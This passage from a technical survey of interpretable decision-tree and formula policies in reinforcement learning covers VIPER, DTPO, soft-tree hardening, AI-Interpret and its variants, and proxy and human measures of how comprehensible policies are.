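*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) grows a tree while learning by trial and error. The tree starts as one leaf, with the same action for every state. For each leaf, the algorithm keeps estimating what would happen if it added one of several possible questions there. It adds a question only if the expected gain in return, weighted by how often the leaf is used, exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly while the tree stays the same and jumps back up after every addition. In a robot navigation task, the trees averaged 20 nodes and a return of −18.6, while an older method for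 growing trees averaged 194 nodes and −75.7. With settings chosen for small size, the new method produced trees of seven nodes, and nine runs out of ten did about as well as the larger trees. The paper doesn't compare the method with imitation, and the method can't remove a question once it has added it.

Topin and colleagues make the tree's tests part of the task. In each state, the learner starts with no information and can either act or run a test, such as whether the position is above 25. Each test narrows the variable's possible range and carries a small penalty. Acting erases the results, and the learner starts again. A neural network can learn to do this, and because its choices depend only on the results so far, it can be converted exactly into a tree. During training, a second network takes the full state as input and helps estimate future reward, but the final tree doesn't need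 it.

On the road with potholes, the new method scored higher than VIPER at every depth limit tested. Without a limit, its best version averaged 49.2 points and VIPER averaged 46.3, barely more than a driver would get by staying in the first lane. In a production-planning task, both methods found optimal policies, but VIPER's trees were about six levels deep and the new method's about four. On the cart and pole, with depth limited to two, VIPER scored a perfect 200 and the new method's versions scored between 198.7 and 200. The new method's largest gain in return came on the pothole road, which its designers built to make copying and pruning fail.

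### Hardening a soft tree

Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their numbers. This doesn't work for an ordinary tree, because a tiny change in a threshold either does nothing or sends a state down a different branch. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* by training a soft tree. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the features and sends the state partly down both branches, in proportions that change smoothly with the sum. The tree combines the outputs of all its leaves to produce the final action.

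People can't follow a blend like that, so the researchers harden the tree after training. Each node keeps only the feature with the largest weight, and each leaf keeps only its most likely action. Suppose a node tests whether 0.6x + 0.5y exceeds 0.33. Hardening drops y, although it matters nearly as much as x, and divides the threshold by 0.6, so the node now tests whether x exceeds 0.55. A state with x = 0.5 and y = 0.9 has a sum of 0.75, so it mostly took the "yes" branch before hardening but takes the "no" branch afterward.

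How much this costs varies from task to task:

| Policy | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Hardened tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Hardened rule list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree copied from the best model | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

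The hardened tree does as well as the soft one on the cart pole, but on the lunar lander it scores 186 points lower and usually fails, while the soft tree is the best policy in the table. If a designer shows people the hardened tree but reports the soft tree's score, that score describes a policy nobody will use.

The copied trees did much worse still, but they are a weak baseline because Silva and colleagues fitted them by plain copying, without the extra rounds of DAgger or the weights of VIPER. Size may also matter. Ringer and Tokic used plain copying too, but allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and their lunar lander tree scored 233, compared with 149 for the network it was copied from. The score of −280.9 is therefore evidence of the risks of plain copying, the crudest kind of imitation, but little evidence about VIPER.

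### Imitation and direct optimisation at the same size

A fairer contest gives both sides a good method and the same number of leaves. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared VIPER with their own algorithm, DTPO, on 17 tasks with at most 16 leaves. DTPO never uses a soft tree or an expert. It starts from a single leaf that chooses at random, then repeats the following steps:

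1. Run the current tree for 10,000 time steps.
2. Estimate which actions turned out better or worse than expected, with the help of a neural network that predicts returns.
3. For each recorded state, raise the target probability of the better actions and lower that of the others.
4. Fit a completely new tree to these targets, and keep it if it improves the objective.

Every tenth round, the algorithm tests a version of the tree that always takes each leaf's most likely action. The best of these versions is the final policy.

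VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, though some of the differences are small and each average covers only three training runs. The large differences are more informative:

| Task | VIPER's expert | VIPER | DTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | −154 | −207 | −628 |
| Crossing a frozen lake (12 × 12) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Navigating a 3D grid | 0 | 0 | 49.3 |
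| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

In the 3D grid and the antelope chase, VIPER failed because its expert had failed, which no method of copying could have fixed. This shouldn't be a concern when the expert is a tablebase or an exact planner. In noughts and crosses, however, the expert was nearly perfect and its 16-leaf copy still scored 0.67, while DTPO found a tree that scored 0.86. This is what we would expect from Topin and colleagues' objection.

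The pendulum is the opposite case. VIPER's result proves that a decent tree with 16 leaves exists, but DTPO didn't find it. Direct optimisation has the right objective, but it has to find good behaviour from scratch and may get stuck, whereas imitation only has to compress behaviour that is already good. The comparison also depends on the allowed tree size. With 128 leaves, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks. With 8 or 16 leaves, VIPER was better on the pendulum, while DTPO was better from 16 leaves upwards on a harder cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down.

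Neither method is guaranteed to find the best tree of its size. For tasks with a limited set of states and fully known rules, a computer can find that tree exactly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), also by Vos and Verwer, reports that VIPER's trees fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Where an exact search is too slow, a designer can run both methods with a tree size people can follow and keep the tree that earns more reward. In Vos and Verwer's experiments, a VIPER run took up to eight hours on one processor core, including training the expert, while a DTPO run usually took at most two hours.

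## Leaving out behaviour that cannot be stated simply

The methods in the previous section try to account for everything the expert does. If the expert behaves in a way that no short rule covers, the tree either grows to fit that behaviour or fails to reproduce it. The AI-Interpret algorithm (Skirzyński et al., 2021) instead sets aside the recorded decisions that are hardest to describe, fits a short formula to the rest, and checks that the formula still earns enough reward.

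### A dollar for every look

The algorithm's main test was a planning game in which a monkey climbs a tree. Three branches lead up from the start. Each passes two locations and then forks to two ends, which makes 12 locations and six possible paths. Every location hides a reward, which may be negative, and the monkey collects the three on its path. Before the climb, the player can look at any hidden reward for $1. The game has three versions, which differ in where the large rewards are. Each location takes one of four values with equal chance:

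| Version | First step | Second step | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | ±2 or ±4 | ±4 or ±8 | ±24 or ±48 |
| Decreasing | ±24 or ±48 | ±4 or ±8 | ±2 or ±4 |
| Constant | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 |

As in the earlier road-trip example, the expert policy governs the planning, so a state is what the player has seen so far. Researchers call such a policy a metalevel policy. The return is the expected total on the path that looks best when the player stops, minus $1 per look. If a player of the increasing version finds −24 at one end and 48 at another and then stops, the return is 48 − 2 = 46, because the two unseen rewards on the path to the 48 average zero. A player who never looks earns nothing on average, so the return ratio has a natural zero in this task, unlike in the petrol drive.

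Skirzyński and colleagues put the number of states at 4¹², or over 16 million, which is the number of ways to fill the tree with rewards. Since each location can also still be hidden, the number of things a player might know is 5¹², or about 244 million. The game is regular enough for a computer to work out the optimal policy exactly by reasoning backwards from the end, as in the petrol example, but the resulting table would be too long for anyone to read.

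### Short enough, good enough, and as close as possible

A description in this work is a formula in disjunctive normal form, like the one for the petrol policy. A person following it can make any look for which the formula is true, and stops when there is no such look.

The designer chooses a vocabulary L, a limit d on the number of predicates in each "and" group, and a lowest acceptable return ratio α. The problem is then to find

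f* = arg max I(f), over formulas f built from L with no group longer than d and J(f)/J(π*) ≥ α

where I(f) is the number of demonstrations that f matches. Length and return are requirements, and only the matching is maximised. If two formulas are both short enough and earn enough, this definition prefers the one that behaves more like the expert, even if the other earns more.

Trying every formula is impractical. The 14,206 predicates that Skirzyński and colleagues used form about 101 million pairs and nearly half a trillion sets of three. AI-Interpret therefore only approximates the solution, and it relies on an older method to propose formulas.

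### The method underneath, and why it often finds nothing

That older method is Logical Program Policies, or LPP, which Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, designed to learn from very few examples. It scores a formula by Bayes' rule:

P(f | demonstrations) ∝ P(f) × P(demonstrations | f)

The first factor, the prior, is the product of the probabilities of the formula's predicates, with simple predicates more probable than complicated ones. The second is the probability of the expert's choices, assuming the expert chooses at random among the actions the formula allows. If the formula allows four actions, the expert's choice has a probability of 1/4.

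Suppose that every predicate has a prior probability of 1/100. One formula has a single predicate and allows four actions in each state, while another has two predicates and allows only the expert's action. After three demonstrations, the short formula scores 1/100 × (1/4)³ = 1/6,400, which is higher than the long formula's 1/10,000. A fourth demonstration lowers the short formula's score to 1/25,600, while the long formula's score stays the same and is now higher. The method therefore chooses a longer formula only when there is enough evidence for it.

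LPP finds candidate formulas by labelling the expert's recorded actions "yes" and the other actions in the same states "no". It fits decision trees to these examples, starting with the simplest predicates and gradually adding others, and converts each tree into a formula. The original version keeps the 25 best formulas and combines their votes to choose each action. Silver and colleagues tested it on six grid-based puzzle games, where policies learned from five or fewer demonstrations could solve every new puzzle.

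The weakness is in the second factor. A formula that forbids even one recorded action gives that action a probability of zero, and multiplying by zero rules out the whole formula. Suppose 1% of an expert's decisions are quirks that no short formula allows. A record of 32 decisions has a 72% chance of containing no quirk, but a record of 256 decisions has only an 8% chance. More data can therefore leave the method without a formula to return. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of a market-trading policy that may have reacted to some rare local event that the vocabulary can't express.

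### Dropping clusters until a short formula works

AI-Interpret applies LPP to smaller and smaller parts of the record:

1. For each demonstration, list which predicates are true.
2. Group demonstrations with similar lists into clusters. The distance between two demonstrations is the number of predicates on which they differ.
3. Fit a formula to each cluster separately, and use it to give the cluster a value.
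4. Discard very small clusters.
5. Fit formulas to all the remaining demonstrations together, first with at most one predicate per group, then two, and so on up to d.
6. Simulate many runs with each formula to estimate its return.
7. Among the formulas whose return ratio is within a tolerance δ of the best, choose the one with the fewest predicates.
8. If its return ratio reaches α, finish. Otherwise drop the cluster with the lowest value and go back to step 5.

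If the algorithm runs out of clusters, it reports that the vocabulary is inadequate for these requirements. The value of a cluster C within the full record D is

V(C) = P(f_C | C) × |C| / |D|

where f_C is the formula that LPP finds for that cluster alone. A cluster has a high value if it is large and a formula describes it well. Suppose 60% of an expert's decisions are looks at the ends, 25% are decisions to stop, and 15% are looks that break ties between equally good paths. If the formulas for these clusters have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the values are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.015. The tie-breaking looks would be the first to go.

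Unlike VIPER's weights, the value does not reflect how much the decisions matter. If the delivery robot's decisions near the kerb were hard to describe, AI-Interpret would drop them early, and only the return test in step 8 could reveal the damage.

AI-Interpret also changes which actions count as negative examples. At the start of the increasing version, all six ends are equally good places to look, but the expert has to pick one. The original LPP would treat the other five as wrong. AI-Interpret can use the expert policy's ratings, so it counts only lower-rated actions as negative examples.

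### The settings

Skirzyński and colleagues used these settings for the three versions of the game:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable return ratio (α) | 0.7 |
| Tolerance (δ) | 0.025 |
| Most predicates in a group (d) | 5 |
| Recorded runs of the expert | 64 |
| Predicates in the vocabulary | 14,206 |
| Simulated runs per formula | 100,000 |
| Smallest cluster kept | 2.5% of the record |
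| Clusters | 18 (increasing, constant) or 23 (decreasing) |

Each recorded run contains several demonstrations, one for every look and one for the decision to stop. The tolerance also applies to α, so a formula can pass with a return ratio slightly below 0.7.

People wrote 41 basic predicates, and a grammar combined them into the full vocabulary. Some describe a single location, such as whether the player has seen it. Others describe the situation as a whole, such as whether the last look revealed the highest possible reward. The rest compare locations within a set. For example, one combined predicate is true of the hidden locations furthest from the start.

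To help choose the number of clusters, a program added up the cluster values for each candidate number and looked for sudden jumps in the total. A jump suggests that dividing the behaviour into more clusters has separated kinds of behaviour that the vocabulary can describe. The researchers ran AI-Interpret with the four most promising numbers and kept the result with the fewest questions.

### Three strategies and their scores

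The algorithm found a strategy for each version of the game:

| Version | Strategy | Average return | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Look at the ends until you find a 48, then stop. | 39.17 | 39.97 | 98% |
| Decreasing | Look at all three first-step locations, then stop. | 28.47 | 30.14 | 94% |
| Constant | Look at first- and second-step locations on the most promising path until you find a 10. Look at the two ends above it. If the best path goes through the 10, stop. Otherwise go back to the lower locations. | 7.03 | 9.33 | 75% |

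The first two strategies are short enough to remember and lose very little of the optimal return. The strategy for the constant version is longer and loses a quarter, but it still passed because α was 0.7.

The rewards are simple enough that we can calculate by hand where some of the lost points go. In the increasing version, there is an 18% chance that none of the six ends hides a 48. The flowchart made from the formula has the player check whether a location is on the highest level among those still hidden. Once the player has seen all the ends, the locations below them pass this check, so the player goes on to look at everything in the tree. The six extra looks cost $6 but raise the reward from the chosen path by only about $3.10 on average. With this flaw, the calculated return is 39.17, which matches the published figure. If the player stopped after seeing all the ends, the return would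 be 39.68, which is much closer to the optimum.

The strategy for the decreasing version has a similar gap. The best of three first-step rewards averages 31.5, and three looks cost $3, which leaves 28.5. But a player who finds a 48 at the first location can't find anything better at the other two. Stopping at a 48 would reduce the average number of looks to 2.3 and raise the return to about 29.2.

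Both omitted behaviours can be stated simply, and the vocabulary contained the words for them. The tolerance is a likely reason they were left out. Stopping after the ends would add 0.013 to the return ratio in the increasing version, and stopping at a 48 would add 0.023 in the decreasing version. Both gains are below the tolerance of 0.025, so AI-Interpret would have chosen the shorter formula even if it had also found the better one. A person might prefer the longer rule, since "stop if you find a 48" is easy to remember and saves work. Counting predicates misses this because every extra condition counts against a formula.

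### What the clustering contributes

To test whether clustering was necessary, Skirzyński and colleagues compared AI-Interpret with LPP alone and with a version that removed demonstrations at random. The random version discarded half of the demonstrations whenever it failed and put some back whenever it succeeded. There were 12 problems, made from four reward patterns (the three above and one more in which rewards grow with distance) and records of 8, 64 or 128 runs. Each method had ten attempts at each problem:

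| Method | Attempts that found a formula | Average share of the optimal return |
|---|---|---|
| LPP alone | 26 of 120 | 19.5% |
| Random removal | 40 of 120 | 31.1% |
| AI-Interpret | 120 of 120 | 87.3% |

A failed attempt counts as zero because the resulting strategy is never to look at anything. Without the failures, LPP's formulas averaged about 90% of the optimum and random removal's about 93%. AI-Interpret's advantage is therefore that it finds a formula more often, not that its formulas are better. The other methods also succeeded mostly on the increasing pattern, which is easy to describe, so these averages would probably be lower on a fair mix of problems.

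LPP did worse with more data, as expected from the argument about quirks. It succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts with 8 recorded runs, but in only 4 of 40 with 128 runs.

More data made AI-Interpret more consistent, but not always better. In the constant version, attempts with 8 recorded runs produced varying formulas, which averaged 91% of the optimum. With 64 runs, every attempt produced the same formula, which reached 75%. AI-Interpret accepts the first formula that reaches α and doesn't check whether dropping one more cluster, or a different one, would give a better formula. A designer with enough computing time should probably also run it on several small samples of the record and compare the results.

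The comparison omits two obvious alternatives. One is to model the expert as making occasional errors, so that a quirk lowers a formula's score instead of reducing it to zero. Silver and colleagues describe a version of LPP for noisy demonstrations, but Skirzyński and colleagues don't report trying it. The other is to ignore the demonstrations and search for short formulas that earn a high return. The formulas from AI-Interpret were small, averaging 2.75 questions after conversion to trees. Testing each predicate on its own with 1,000 simulated runs would take about 14 million runs. AI-Interpret can use up to 9 million when it starts with 18 clusters, because it may test five formulas in each of 18 rounds. Sets of two or more predicates would need a more efficient search, but it isn't clear that imitation is the best way to find strategies this short.

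### From a formula to a flowchart

A program can turn the chosen formula into a decision tree, but the tree's questions are still written in code, so Skirzyński and colleagues translated them by hand. For example, the predicate about the last reward became "Was the previously observed value a 48?" After pilot tests, they also adjusted the wording based on participants' comments and preferences.

The resulting flowcharts end in either "Click it" or "Don't click it". To use one, a player has to think of a location and work through the questions to find out whether looking there is allowed. If it isn't, the player has to try another location. The player should stop only when the flowchart gives "Don't click it" for every hidden location, and there may be up to 12 to check. Some questions, such as the one about the 48, have the same answer for every location, but the player has to answer the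 others again each time.

Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, call such flowcharts tedious for this reason. They developed an algorithm, DNF2LTL, to turn the same formulas into instructions that tell people what to do next. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, and LTL for linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens next and what holds until something else happens.

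A formula that describes looking at the first-step locations before anything else shows how it works. In words, the formula allows a look if

(the location is hidden, it is on the first step, and some first-step locations are still hidden) or (the location is hidden and the player has seen all first-step locations)

DNF2LTL splits this at the "or" into two groups and checks the recorded runs to see when each group holds. In every run, the group about first-step locations holds for the first three looks and the other group holds after that, which gives the order of the steps. The algorithm then searches a list of allowed conditions for one that is false during the first three looks and true afterwards, such as "the player has seen all first-step locations". The result is an instruction to look at first-step locations until that condition is met, and then move to the next step.

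The algorithm can also produce instructions to skip a step, repeat it for as long as possible, or go back to an earlier one. Finally, it removes predicates one at a time whenever doing so makes the recorded runs more probable. For example, once the step has an "until", it doesn't need the condition that some first-step locations are still hidden.

For the increasing version, Becker and colleagues obtained a single step: look at the hidden locations furthest from the start, until you have seen all the ends or found the highest reward. This step restores the missing stopping rule. The conversion made the strategy easier to use and also slightly better, since it earns 39.68 instead of 39.17 if people follow it exactly.

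Templates and a dictionary then put the steps into ordinary language. The templates have slots for an action, an object and a reward, so "look up", "hotels" and "prices" give advice for planning a road trip. For choosing a mortgage, the same step became advice to check the interest rates for the most distant years first. Becker and colleagues used pilot studies to choose the wording that people followed most closely. The borrowed strategy did not fit perfectly, because the mortgage advice also included stopping if people found the lowest possible rate, which never happened in the task.

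The conversion can leave out behaviour too. If the recorded runs follow several different sequences, the algorithm generates a procedure for each but returns only the one that best explains the runs. Someone using this procedure wouldn't know that the expert sometimes proceeds differently. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that both stages simplify, and that some optimal strategies may be too complicated to approximate in words.

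### A check against strategies found by hand

When AI-Interpret imitates an optimal policy, nobody has an independent list of the habits it should have described. In *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021) used it to describe how people plan without help, for which such a list existed. Jain and other colleagues had already identified 79 strategies by hand from recordings of 180 people playing the increasing version.

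The new method, Human-Interpret, sorts people's sequences of looks into up to 20 clusters. It fits a policy to each cluster, generates demonstrations from that policy, and passes them to AI-Interpret and then to DNF2LTL. It repeats the whole process ten times and keeps the strategies that appear at least seven times, to filter out chance results.

The return test had to change, because people's strategies are often poor. Suppose a person's strategy earns 1 point and the optimal policy earns 100. A formula that earns 50 would easily reach 70% of the person's return, but it would be a bad description of what the person does. Human-Interpret therefore measures the difference between the two returns as a share of the optimum:

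divergence(f) = (J(f) − J(person's policy)) / J(π*)

In this example, the divergence is 0.49, well above the researchers' limit of 0.2. A strategy that earns much less than the person does would also satisfy the formula as printed, so the limit should apply to differences in both directions.

Human-Interpret returned five strategies. Four matched strategies on the hand-made list and together accounted for 51% of people's planning decisions. The fifth was almost right. It tells the player to look at all the ends, two neighbouring ends at a time, but omits the matching strategy's rule for stopping early. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder blame the removal of demonstrations, which probably discarded the decisions that showed when people stop. The error passed the filter because it occurred in most of the ten runs.

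Human-Interpret also missed one of the three most important strategies on the list. In about 6% of rounds, people stopped after finding the second-highest reward twice in a row. None of the more than 14,000 predicates in the vocabulary could express "second-highest reward". Removing demonstrations in such a case can make other behaviour possible to describe, but describing the missed strategy would still require a new predicate.

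Overall, AI-Interpret used only 67% of the decisions it received from the clusters. The rest still counted towards the estimates of how often people used each strategy, so those estimates are probably too high. The same problem would arise if a designer fitted a strategy to two-thirds of an expert's recorded decisions and then claimed that it covers everything the expert does.

### Who notices what is missing

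In the 12 test problems, AI-Interpret used 59% of the expert's decisions on average and set aside the rest. It used 84% in the increasing version and just over half in the decreasing and constant versions. Only one of the descriptions was based on all the decisions. A formula may still allow the expert's action in a case that AI-Interpret set aside, so these figures don't measure how often the formulas agree with the expert.

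Someone who only wants to do well at the task may not notice what the strategy leaves out. The strategy for the decreasing version came from about half of the record and still earns 94% of the optimal return. A thoughtful player may even fix the strategy by stopping after finding a 48.

Someone who wants to predict the expert is worse off, because the flowchart leaves out the decisions that don't fit and doesn't show that anything is missing. Someone checking the expert for strange habits is worst off, because AI-Interpret removes clusters for being small or hard to describe, and strange habits are likely to be both. Passing the return test shows only that the discarded behaviour added little to the average return in the simulated runs.

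This is fairly easy to fix. The algorithm identifies the demonstrations it drops, so a designer can check how many of them the final formula still matches and print a few that it doesn't. The optimal values for this game are also known, so a program can calculate how much return each mismatch loses. An inspector could then start with the exceptions instead of assuming there are none.

### A hand-made vocabulary and a forgiving task

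Skirzyński and colleagues present removing demonstrations partly as a way to save the time designers spend perfecting a vocabulary. The results partly support this, since LPP failed most of the time with the same vocabulary, but that vocabulary was already very good. Its writers had studied the game for years, and it included ideas such as the most promising path and the highest possible reward. For Human-Interpret, analysing the problem and preparing the vocabulary took about two weeks, even though the researchers could adapt the existing predicates. The whole project took about 20 days, compared with 120 days for the analysis by hand.

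Applying the method to a new subject takes more of this work. Becker and colleagues could switch from the monkey task to hotels and mortgages by changing the dictionary, because they had chosen tasks with the same underlying structure. They expect that chess, for example, may need new predicates. They also say that their rules for producing text probably won't work well for every application.

The game was small, too. In 2021, standard methods for computing the optimal planning policy couldn't handle more than 20 to 30 locations, although the same group was developing methods for thousands. AI-Interpret doesn't need an optimal expert, but it does need a simulator fast enough to test every formula over 100,000 runs. That is easy for a game that lasts a few looks and much harder for a robot or a long chess endgame.

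Another limit is that mistakes in this game cost little. An unnecessary look costs $1, and a player who stops too early still gets to climb the best path found so far. Leaving out a few of the expert's habits therefore lowers the return gradually, and the algorithm can simplify a lot before the return falls to 70%. In a task where one wrong move turns a win into a loss, a formula fitted to half of the expert's decisions might earn almost nothing. AI-Interpret would then keep dropping clusters and could end up with no strategy.

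## Measuring comprehensibility and comparing candidates

A designer who tries AI-Interpret with several return limits, runs VIPER at a few tree sizes and prunes the results may produce dozens of descriptions of one expert. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually rank the candidates first with proxy measures, which a computer can calculate without anyone reading the descriptions.

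### What the usual measures count

The petrol tree is small enough to work out the common ones by hand:

| Measure | Petrol tree | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 | How often anyone takes the longest path |
| Leaves | 4 | How few of them matter for one decision |
| Distinct predicates | 3 | Whether people already know the predicates |
| Description length | 22 words as a rule list, 16 as a formula | Work hidden behind a short name such as "king area" |
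| Questions per decision | 1.9 on average | Branches people must remember but seldom use |

The two word counts are for the same policy, so description length partly measures the notation.

Another proxy is verification time, which is how long a computer takes to prove a property of the policy. Bastani and colleagues' smaller Pong tree did well on this measure. Verification time matters to someone inspecting a policy with a computer, but people can follow a strategy without proving anything about it.

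*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) uses questions per decision to make neural networks easier to follow. During training, a program fits a tree to the network's current predictions and penalises the network if the tree needs many questions on average. This average depends on the states it covers, so a strategy could require two questions in routine states and nine in an emergency, and still have a low average because emergencies are rare.

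One tree can be simpler than another by depth but more complex by leaf count. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016) explains this difference through simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy would do. Lipton points out that this can refer to the work needed for one output or to the size of the whole model. In a tree, the number of nodes can grow much faster than the path from the top to a leaf. Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable in itself, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree.

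### Forty thousand policies on one scale

Kohler and colleagues estimated the work of making a single decision from the time a processor takes to choose one action, and the work of reading the whole policy from the program's size in bytes.

Raw timings would be misleading, because software libraries run some kinds of model with fast array operations and others step by step. The researchers therefore rewrote each policy as plain Python that does one operation after another, which they call unfolding. For example, a linear policy for a car stuck in a valley becomes three sums, and the car takes the action with the highest. The first sum is

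0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575

Before unfolding, policies of the same kind had almost identical scores even when one had many times more parameters than another.

Of the roughly 40,000 policies, about 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. They included linear rules, networks, ordinary trees and oblique trees, which split on a weighted sum of features instead of a single feature. Trees were faster than networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

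No single kind of policy offered the best compromise between return and simplicity on every task. A network did best on the lunar lander and a tree did best on Pong, whichever measure the researchers used. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of how complex a task's good policies would be. On the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 features, none of the fitted policies reached the score that counted as solving the game.

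Kohler and colleagues check their proxies in two ways. First, processor time ranks trees ahead of equations and networks, as earlier user studies did. But many crude measures would give the same ranking, and byte count doesn't consistently do so. Second, using 500 random queries per task, they found that networks with worse scores took much longer to verify. They left out trees because verifying them requires different software. This second check shows that machine measures agree with one another, but people may still rank the policies differently.

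### Processor time and human effort

The car policy shows how the time a processor takes to run a policy could differ from the effort a person needs to follow it. With the car at position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the three sums are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car takes the third action. This requires six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons. A processor does each in a tiny fraction of a second, but a person can compare two numbers at a glance and may need paper to multiply 30.830 by 0.01. The processor's time also doesn't depend on whether a driver could see the velocity.

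The best evidence on whether the number of steps a machine takes to run a model tracks the effort a person needs comes from Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to run small models by hand, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted-sum model) and a tiny neural network, with on-screen instructions for every calculation. They then predicted what the model would do if one input changed slightly. Guessing would give 50% on both tasks.

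| Model | Correct output | Correct after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each input. A path of five questions in one tree took 17 operations and a path of ten took 32. People took longer when the count was higher, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose.

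This supports counting steps as a rough guide to time, at least when people have to carry out every step. It gives weaker support for using step counts to compare a tree with an equation. The networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the kind of step. Kohler and colleagues also measured run time in seconds, which depends on the processor as well as the number of steps.

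### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

A good proxy should give more weight to steps that take people longer. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Isaac Lage and colleagues estimated such weights using the questions about aliens described earlier. They wrote the rules by hand so they could vary one feature at a time. Half of the experiments were about recipes and half about medicines.

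The table gives the average extra time for each addition:

| Addition | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

The effect of repetition was small enough that it could be due to chance. Lage and colleagues note that designers of rule-learning programs have worked hard to avoid overlapping conditions, and suggest that controlling length and new concepts might be more useful.

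By these figures, a new concept must remove five or six lines to save any time. That threshold is probably too high for a strategy people use often. Participants met new definitions in each question, whereas a chess player learns "king area" once and then uses it all game. Participants also needed every concept to find the answer but could skip most of the extra lines.

More surprisingly, participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. They may have lost time looking back and forth between the definition and the rule. Someone who knows the concept by heart wouldn't have to do this, so the result applies best to unfamiliar text.

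None of the additions had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first, and they think the difficulty made participants slower rather than less accurate. They would expect more mistakes under a time limit. The participants were also better than average at the task, since only 367 of the 900 recruits passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

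The right weights probably depend on the task. Slack and colleagues mention a related experiment in which the proxy that best suited people, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, differed between datasets.

### Scoring a policy with language models

Counts like these ignore meaning, so two programs of equal length get the same score even if one has an obvious plan and the other is a jumble. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a score that could tell them apart. One language model explains the program in ordinary words, and a second model, which sees only the explanation, tries to write the program again. A third checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon, since the first model could otherwise dictate the code line by line. For n programs, the score is

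LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′)

where π is the original program, π′ is the reconstruction, and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. The second model gets five attempts for each program, and the best one counts.

Bashir and colleagues had no readers' judgments to compare with, so they made programs harder to read on purpose. They took policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game with workers and soldiers, and added lines that did nothing. With B as the share of matching actions, the scores were:

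| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a program | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores fall as expected, to 0.732 for the most heavily padded programs. But a different policy picked at random from the same set of 20 matched the original's actions 73.3% of the time, so by this measure the explanations of those programs gave no benefit.

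Useless lines are only one source of difficulty, and pruning would remove most of them from a real candidate. Bashir and colleagues also warn that a language model may know a game far better than the beginners learning it, and that a program trained to maximise the score might get code into the explanation. They used GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. Today's models are much better at reading tangled code, so they may reconstruct clear and muddled programs equally well, and the score would then no longer distinguish them.

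Kohler and colleagues consider language models too inefficient for experiments with tens of thousands of policies. That inefficiency hardly matters for a shortlist of five, and the written explanations may be more useful than the scores because they let a designer see which parts the model got wrong.

### Predictions, times and ratings

Most studies that do involve people measure how well participants predict the policy's action, how long they take, and how they rate the description.

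A prediction score means little without a baseline. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), one game-playing expert took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so anyone who noticed this could predict it perfectly without understanding anything else about it. The baseline should be the score of a reader who always names the most common action.

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire about three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what it would do in five states and then rated how easy it was to interpret and use. They rated both the tree and the list higher than the network and finished faster with them. All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

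The network was simplified by reducing its weights to make the arithmetic manageable. After seeing the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up on it. But the paper doesn't report how many predictions were correct, so we can't tell whether the faster answers were also right. The test statistics suggest that participants liked the tree slightly better than the list but were slightly faster with the list, though a sample of 15 is too small to support firm conclusions about these differences.

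In the human study in *ReShap*, 50 people predicted a decision tree's action in four states of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The study recorded accuracy, response time and trust on a five-point scale. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) had used the same design with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Participants in both studies saw only one kind of description, so the results don't show whether another kind would have been easier.

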